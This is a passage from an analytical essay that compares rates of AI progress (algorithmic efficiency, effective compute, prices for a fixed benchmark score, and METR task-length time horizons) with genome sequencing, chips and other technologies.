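Hernandez and Brown used the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 model that renewed interest in neural networks, as their fixed result. AlexNet sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories, and its top five guesses include the right category for 79.1% of them. Hernandez and Brown took published code for later models and trained each one from scratch until it did as well as AlexNet. To calculate the operations used in training, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images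 in one pass through the collection and by the number of passes.

EfficientNet-b0, a model from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it used 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. Spread over seven years, that is an improvement by a factor of 1.7 a year. Under Moore's law, chips became about 11 times more efficient in the same period, so by this measure better methods contributed more than better chips.

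The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet was only 0.3 percentage points below its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, or a factor of 1.6 a year. Hernandez and Brown also slightly changed how fast the later models adjusted their parameters, which often raised those models' measured efficiency two- to fourfold. However, a more demanding target in the same field gave nearly the same rate of improvement, and efficiency in machine translation rose much faster, by 61-fold in three years.

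"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" describes its 44-fold estimate as probably too low for all algorithmic progress, because the method counts only improvements made after a result is first achieved. The estimate therefore leaves out the progress needed to bring image recognition to AlexNet's level.

Software had improved this fast before. Hernandez and Brown describe a test of commercial programs for mixed-integer problems, which involve finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft to send to each city. On 1,892 real problems, with the hardware held fixed, the programs became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years. That is a factor of 1.9 a year, slightly higher than the figure for AlexNet and sustained for three times as long. The total speedup was almost 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's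 law. However, the test was designed by the head of a company that sold such programs, so he had a reason to want a large number. Hernandez and Brown also know of no related field with more measured progress in those years. In a wider survey from 2013, Katja Grace looked at chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of optimization problem, and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. She called even these estimates optimistic, partly because problems with fast progress attract more attention.

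Image recognition improved quickly, but other software had already improved at that pace over a longer period. Any evidence that AI has set a record for algorithmic progress would therefore have to come from language models.

### Estimates for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a widely used estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls about 3-fold a year. The estimate covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Several later estimates are much higher, including one in a 2025 follow-up by Ho and others, one by Parker Whitfill and two co-authors, and one by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, collected them in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post that gives his own views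 rather than the institute's.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and others, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold (median), 20-fold (overall guess) | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own guess in the post | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

All the central estimates beat the 1.9 a year of the mixed-integer programs, but every range reaches down to about that rate.

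Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Scher picked levels of capability, found the models that had reached each one, and measured how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. This is simple, but there are few models at any one level, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year, which is absurd. Ho and colleagues instead fitted one formula to many models at once, but their formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times lower because of this assumption.

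Matching an existing model is also easier than building a better one, because a developer can use the existing model's answers as training material, a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT and took only 3% of the compute. But somebody had to train BERT first, and researchers usually leave that out when they count the compute of the smaller model. Distillation therefore makes catching up appear to take very little compute, but it doesn't help anyone build a model better than the best existing one. Estimates like Scher's are useful for predicting how soon a competitor with a smaller budget can match today's best models, but they are a poor measure of how fast the best models improve.

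The estimates also differ in what they include. Most barely cover post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers, because few developers publish how much compute they use for it. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times the compute, but this was a single gain rather than a yearly rate. Agreement between estimates can also mislead, because they may cover different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three sources that give a 3- to 4-fold improvement a year and points out that two of them concern the compute needed to train a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one.

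Ho's simplest illustration compares two models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores much higher on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, and from this he derives a 2- to 5-fold annual gain in compute efficiency. By Epoch AI's figures, however, the newer model was trained on about 60 times as much text. The gain in compute efficiency came partly from training a smaller model on much more data.

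### Gains that appear only at scale

Two groups have measured algorithmic progress by experiment instead of inferring it from published models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of published model-building recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Upgrading both at once cut it 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold cut that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

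Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall. They swapped components of a small language model for older or newer ones, one at a time, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Multiplying the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold reduction. In both experiments, the combined gain was about a third of the product. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore probably give an estimate of progress that is much too high.

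The work of Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. But Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, even after adding other researchers' figures for improvements they hadn't tested.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that some algorithmic improvements help more when a developer has more compute. Before 2017, a standard language model was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. Transformers, which replaced LSTMs, compare all the words in a passage at once. When the researchers trained both kinds at several sizes, the Transformers' error fell more steeply as compute rose. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for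 a notable model, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to early Transformers.

One other gain also depended on scale. An influential 2020 paper had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used their Chinchilla model to show that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size, which gave another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. All other changes together gave a 2.6-fold gain. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it when measured in logarithms.

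The yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. If nobody invented anything for a few years but compute budgets kept growing about 4-fold a year, efficiency would still seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because larger budgets increase the advantage that Transformers already have. It wouldn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms would then be an additional benefit of larger compute budgets.

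The evidence for this is suggestive but far from conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and their LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 comes from extending a line across about five powers of ten. Ho and colleagues considered the possibility in 2024 but dismissed it because, when they let the steepness in their formula change over time, the fitted change was tiny. Gundlach's experiment is better evidence than Ho's fit, because compute and calendar time rise together in the published record and their effects are very hard to separate. But scale can't explain all of the improvement either. Ho points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

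Patel and Han's results fit this account. Their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs doesn't appear in their figures, and their models were too small to show gains that come with scale. They argue that the main value of research on model design was to make very large training runs possible, because older designs tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. If so, money alone could not have bought the growth in compute, and a developer with a billion dollars in 2012 could not have trained Grok 4.

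*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas. The usual assumption is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 1,000, capability rises 100-fold under the usual formula but only 10-fold under the alternative, where further inventions add nothing until T grows. The paper also offers another explanation of the evidence, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found methods that suit small ones.

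### More input than output

Douglas and Verstyuk compare growth in computing power with growth in AI research output. Computing power doubles about every two years (41% growth a year), while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents double about every ten (7% a year). Their benchmark index, built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, doubles every 2.5 to 3 years (26% to 32% a year).

They explain the gap with a standard formula from economics, output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. The exponents come from national accounts, in which research firms spend about 80% of the value they add on pay. Doubling computing power multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. With the same number of researchers, it takes five doublings of computing power, or ten years, to double output.

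The match with papers and patents is neat, but papers are a poor measure of how good AI is. The computing figure covers all US investment in computers and assumes that AI's share stays constant. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of that investment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, so AI's share probably grew a lot, which may be why benchmark results grew faster than the formula predicts. Taken at face value, the index shows AI improving faster than about five in six of the technology domains that Singh and colleagues studied, but more slowly than integrated circuits. However, its units are arbitrary, and it rises when researchers create new benchmarks as well as when models get better at old ones.

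### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer using the old methods would need to get today's result. It equals training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown calculated that it grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, as the compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency at AlexNet's task grew 25-fold. Moore's law accounts for a factor of 8 in the growth of training compute, and the remaining factor of 37,500 came from bigger budgets and running more chips in parallel. On a logarithmic scale, budgets and parallelism account for two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms for a fifth.

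For recent years, Genewein and colleagues multiply a factor of 1.5 for better chips by 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down to 10-fold a year. With Epoch AI's figure of 5-fold growth in training compute, the product depends mostly on which estimate of algorithmic efficiency one uses.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | Without growth in spending |
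|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (Patel and Han) | 7.9-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 3 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 15-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 10 (Ho's own guess) | 50-fold | 15-fold |

The middle column helps in judging how far behind a developer with old methods and an old budget would be, but it doesn't measure how fast AI gets more capable. With the exponent of 0.093, a 15-fold increase in effective compute removes only 22% of the error above the floor. The multiplication also assumes that efficiency and compute grow independently. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the efficiency gain occurred only because compute grew, so a forecast in which spending levels off but efficiency keeps rising at its old rate will be too optimistic.

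The last column is the one to compare with earlier technologies because it shows roughly how fast the cost of computing a fixed result falls. It multiplies the efficiency gain by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar. The cost of genome sequencing fell 3.5-fold a year in its fastest six years. AI's cost falls faster than that by Ho and colleagues' estimate, but more slowly by Patel and Han's.

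The figures of Gundlach and colleagues allow a longer comparison, from 2012 to 2023. Over those eleven years, Moore's law gives a 45-fold improvement in hardware. Combined with algorithmic gains of less than 100-fold at small scale, this lowered the cost of a fixed result by at most 2.1-fold a year. At the scale of 2023, the cost fell about 3-fold a year. Sequencing costs fell 2.4-fold a year between 2001 and early 2013, so AI would have been slower than sequencing at small scale and faster at large scale. However, the large-scale figure for AI is hypothetical, because it compares today's models with an enormous LSTM that nobody built, whereas the sequencing figure starts from the roughly $95 million that laboratories paid to sequence a genome in 2001.

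## The price of a fixed level of performance

AI developers publish what they charge for using their models. These prices are much closer to the cost curves of solar modules and genome sequencing than training compute is, because they are in dollars and can be compared at a fixed level of quality. This is done by tracking the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark score.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly rate

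Developers charge more for the tokens a model generates than for the tokens a customer sends. Epoch AI combines the two prices into one, giving the price of sent tokens three times the weight of the other. It then chooses a score, such as the 64.8% that GPT-3.5 got on MMLU, and goes through the models in order of release, keeping each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any earlier model. For GPT-3.5's score, this leaves seven prices. Finally, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of the prices.

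| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 64.8% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (new version) | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The first and last rows are the best-known example of falling AI prices because of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The price fell 286-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Stanford HAI gives the time as "approximately 18 months", but it is 23 months, or 1.92 years. The natural logarithm of 286 is 5.66, and 5.66 / 1.92 = 2.95, which corresponds to a factor of 19 a year. Using 18 months would give a factor of 43 a year.

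A line fitted to all seven prices falls about 16-fold a year. Much of that comes from the first step, when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 after three months with a model at a tenth of the price. Epoch AI also fitted a line for GPT-3.5 Turbo's slightly higher score of 68%. Every model in the table except GPT-3.5 reaches that score, so this line leaves out only the starting price of $20, and it falls about 9-fold a year.

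The same records cast doubt on Altman's example of a 150-fold fall between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at $37.50 in March 2023 and GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024 and $4.38 that August, a five- to ninefold fall. His figure fits the smaller GPT-4o mini, which cost $0.26, or 144 times less than GPT-4. GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, but scored lower on MMLU. Whether it offered the same "given level of AI" as GPT-4 therefore depends on the test.

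### Why the rates run from 9 to 900

Epoch AI repeated the procedure for six benchmarks, using the score of each record-setting model as a new performance level. Prices fell by a median of 50-fold a year, with a range of 9-fold to 900-fold. When Epoch AI excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold a year.

The steepest price decline in the data, 900-fold per year, is extrapolated from a 63-fold fall over seven months. It tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level science questions. The trend line is fitted to four prices from May to December 2024 ($7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12), the minimum number Epoch AI accepts. Most of the fall came in one step at the end, when Microsoft released a small model called Phi 4. Phi 4 matched GPT-4o on the science questions, but its Chatbot Arena rating was lower than that of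 GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, so $0.12 did not buy a model as good as GPT-4o for general use.

At the other end of the range, the 9-fold rates are for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance and cover a year and a half or more. The long series are the better guide to a lasting rate, and those series show some of the slowest rates.

### Pricing the whole answer

Price per token is a misleading comparison when some models need many more tokens than others, as reasoning models do. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs five times as much. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models from its token-price analysis for this reason, so the analysis omits many of the best models released since late 2024.

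The alternative is to price the finished task. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. (Gundlach also led the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers.) They then fitted this formula:

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

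The middle term accounts for better scores costing more, so c measures how cost changes each year at a constant score. For GPQA Diamond, c is about −1.67, so the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, good-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
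|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in cost as 5- to 10-fold a year. The software result rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes values below 1, which would mean that the cost rose. The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

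They offer three reasons for finding a slower fall than Epoch AI's 50-fold. They count the tokens used, their data begin later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The first two reasons explain less than they seem to. Epoch AI had already excluded reasoning models, and when it checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark, the largest gap was a factor of two (200-fold a year instead of 400-fold). Starting later should, if anything, have raised the rate of decline, since Epoch AI's median rate quadrupled when it used only data from 2024 onwards.

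A likelier reason is where each series starts. Epoch AI begins with the first model to reach a given level, which is often large and expensive, so cheaper models can undercut it quickly. A regression across all scores gives less weight to those first months. Epoch AI's more recent work also suggests that the price decline slows over time. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper article about that work, the cost fell 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter after two years. These rates compound to a 75-fold drop a year at first and a less than 5-fold drop a year later on.

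That newer work measures the price of whole answers, including those from reasoning models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises it. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. This rate is far below Epoch AI's earlier median and close to the top of the range in Gundlach and colleagues' summary.

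In the example given with the 13-fold figure, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Tabarrok (2026) puts the fall at about 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. That is about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate.

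### The best models cost more to run

Although old levels of performance get cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They use a hypothetical case to show how both can happen. If the price of running a model falls 10-fold, but the next improvement needs 100 times as much computation, the new record score costs 10 times as much as the old one did.

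Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more per answer. Among good-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when cost was held constant. This difference was much smaller for mathematics and software. It disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but there were just seven of those.

Someone who always wants the best model may see their bills rise in the same year that a 13-fold price fall is reported. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, stressed that users pay for long reasoning every time they use a model, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI replied that the higher bills may be short-lived because the cost of any particular level of performance falls so fast. This is true for users who are content with last year's level.

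### An index of the whole market

The studies above follow the cheapest models, but a statistical agency that wanted to include AI in a price index would need to cover every model on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, attempted this with 21,024 list prices and a capability score for each model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks.

The simplest index follows each model's own price from month to month, and it fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and an index of this kind misses the improvement. Zhu's main index is a hedonic one, which uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for quality and then removes the effect of quality from the price:

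ln(price) = a + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changed. The average list price rose slightly over the period, by 0.07 a year in logarithms. But the average capability of the models on sale rose by almost one and a half standard deviations in those 18 months, and β was typically 0.56, so a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 1.75 times as much. At market prices, the gain in capability alone would have raised the average log price by 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year. This is an annual price fall of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%, and means that a dollar bought 1.7 times as much capability each year.

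That is far less than 13-fold. Averaging over expensive models explains only part of the gap, because the lowest token price among models above the January 2025 median capability also fell by just 37% a year. A small model can match an old record on one exam more easily than on a combined score from many. Newer models may also need fewer tokens to do the same work, which would make the cost of a task fall faster than the price of a token.

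Zhu tried to test this last possibility by multiplying prices by the tokens each model used on a fixed set of tasks. Depending on the method and the months covered, the estimated annual change in the logarithm of the quality-adjusted price per task was +0.31, +0.79 or −0.48. All the confidence intervals include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from the paper's first version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some performance level in Epoch AI's data. These results therefore neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

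Zhu does treat as established the narrower claim that quality-adjusted token prices fell several times faster than an index of unchanged models shows, and that all of the fall came from better models entering the market. The exact rate is uncertain. Half of the total change came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. The index also counts every model equally, regardless of how many people use it. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a related index fell 7-fold in a year when unweighted and 22-fold when weighted by tokens used, although these models came from a single marketplace.

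*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also finds slow price declines. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fell by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. But today's economy model is much better than one from 2023, so prices by market tier understate how fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper.

### Margins, subsidies and training for the test

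All these studies measure prices, and a price can fall because the seller accepts less profit. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins drove its results. Gundlach and colleagues tested for this by looking separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so many companies sell access to the same one, and competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell almost as fast for open-weight models as for all models (4.6-fold a year against 5.3-fold). On the mathematics benchmark, the gap was much larger (4.7-fold against 11.7-fold), so falling margins may explain part of the steepest rate, though the confidence intervals overlap.

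Better chips account for a small share of the fall in price, because their performance per dollar grows only about 1.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Gundlach and colleagues remove the effect of cheaper hardware from the open-weight figures and attribute the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms, which they define broadly to include better training data. This matches Ho and colleagues' 3-fold estimate for training compute.

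Subsidies are harder to detect. A company that sells below cost to win customers makes the technology look cheaper than it is, and its price may go back up later. Discounts for large customers have the opposite effect, because those customers pay less than the list prices in these studies. Nobody outside the companies knows how large either effect is.

Benchmark scores can also overstate a cheap model's quality. The model may reach an old score only because its developer trained it on the benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, or tuned it for that kind of question. Epoch AI thinks developers have used knowledge of benchmarks in training more often since 2024, the same period in which it measured the fastest price falls. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Epoch AI repeats this warning for the 13-fold estimate.

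In Zhu's data, ten older benchmarks link the early models to the recent ones on the capability scale. Of the nine that Zhu could check, six behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if later models had seen the questions. Models from different years differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that any developer trained on the test. Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the distances between models on the scale. As a result, with the capability scores taken at face value, the estimated rate of price decline fell from 59% a year to 32%. Two capability scales can therefore rank models in nearly the same order and still give very different rates of price decline.

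### Next to sequencing and computing

Roodman and Bye write that AI has become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. These ratios compare how often the price halves. The price of a given AI score falls 13-fold a year, so it halves every 3.2 months, while the cost of sequencing a genome halved every 14 months on average.

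| Series | Period | Improvement factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI, token price for a fixed score (Epoch AI, median) | 2021 to early 2025 | 50 |
| AI, cost of a fixed score (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| AI, cost of a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 |
| AI, token price across the market (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Genome sequencing, fastest six years | 2007 to 2013 | 3.5 |
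| Genome sequencing, whole series | 2001 to 2022 | 1.8 |
| Transistors | 38 years | 1.65 |

The comparison is uneven because the periods differ. Roodman and Bye describe five years of falling AI prices, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch AI tracked the cost only from 2023 and extrapolated to earlier years. The computing series covers about 60 years, including slow periods, and ends in 2001. The cost of sequencing fell about 20-fold in its best single year, faster than AI's average of 13-fold a year.

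Over six years, however, AI has a good chance of beating sequencing's best record. If the cost of a fixed score fell 13-fold a year for three years and then 4.7-fold a year, the slower rate in Epoch AI's data, for another three, the average would be 7.8-fold a year, more than twice sequencing's 3.5. At the rate Zhu finds for the market as a whole, AI would fall far short of sequencing's rate.

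## The length of task an AI system can complete

Prices show how cheaply a model can match an old result, but they don't measure how much harder the best models' work has become. METR tries to measure this with the time horizon, which is the basis for O'Neill and colleagues' "three times more capable" a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors and AI researchers study the chart from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people, for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

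### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

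The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the result. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour.

METR then gives the same tasks to an agent, meaning a model together with a harness (the software that supplies its tools and runs it step by step). The agent attempts each task six times. A logistic curve relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

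ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × ln(t)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and b describes how quickly the odds shrink as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the odds are 1, and the 80% time horizon is the value at which they are 4.

Here is an invented agent with 30 runs at each of five task lengths.

| Human time | Successful runs out of 30 | Chance of success on the curve |
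|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 28 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6% |

With t in minutes, the curve in the last column is odds = 60 / t, so a task four times as long has a quarter of the odds of success. The agent's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The calculation does not use the time the agent spends on a task. METR says agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

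An agent's odds of success can also vary among tasks of the same length, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every one-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Real curves can be much flatter than the invented one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first results as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a b of 0.58. On such a flat curve, a modest improvement moves the horizon a long way. If the model's success rate on five-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60% and b stayed the same, its horizon would double. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that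 number is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

### The series since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR replaced its first set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows below come from the table METR (2026) published with it.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
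|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| *Correction of 3 March 2026* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
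| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 (added to chart) | at least 16 hours | – |

The correction fixed a mistake in how METR had applied regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. It cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The later values in the upper part of the table are therefore somewhat too high, though the error is small compared with their confidence intervals.

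The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is very wide because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. Estimating the task length at which success falls to 50% requires failures as well as successes, and this model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The problem was worse for Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that it can't measure reliably above 16 hours with these tasks, so the last row is only a lower bound, and we can't tell from it how much better the model was than its predecessor.

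### Three doubling times from one table

The calculated growth rate of time horizons depends heavily on the start date. METR reports these doubling times for the most capable models up to late 2025.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
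| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Extended for two years, the slowest of the new rates multiplies the horizon by 13 and the fastest by about 300.

The rate since 2024 is so high partly because the horizon barely grew the year before. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the version released that November had one of 3.6 minutes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of only five or six minutes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. A trend that starts in 2024 therefore leaves out most of the flat period and includes almost all of the rise, as would a trend for genome sequencing that started in 2007.

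The gain from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have been easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

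That can't explain the later growth, which happened above the 30-minute mark. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from one hour to about 12 hours in a year, doubling every 102 days. If the true value for Claude Opus 4.6 was five hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was 157 days, still shorter than the long-run trend of 196 days.

The measured growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. Switching to the new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mainly because it lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 (by 35% and 57%) and raised those for newer models such as GPT-5 (by 55%). METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but it had no strict rule for selecting tasks, so another reasonable selection could have given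 a different rate.

### Few long tasks with measured times

The new suite has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them. The other 26 times are estimates, so a horizon of 12 or 16 hours depends largely on somebody's judgement of how long a task would take.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times in several ways and found that doubling times always changed by less than 10%. The horizons changed far more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and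 accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

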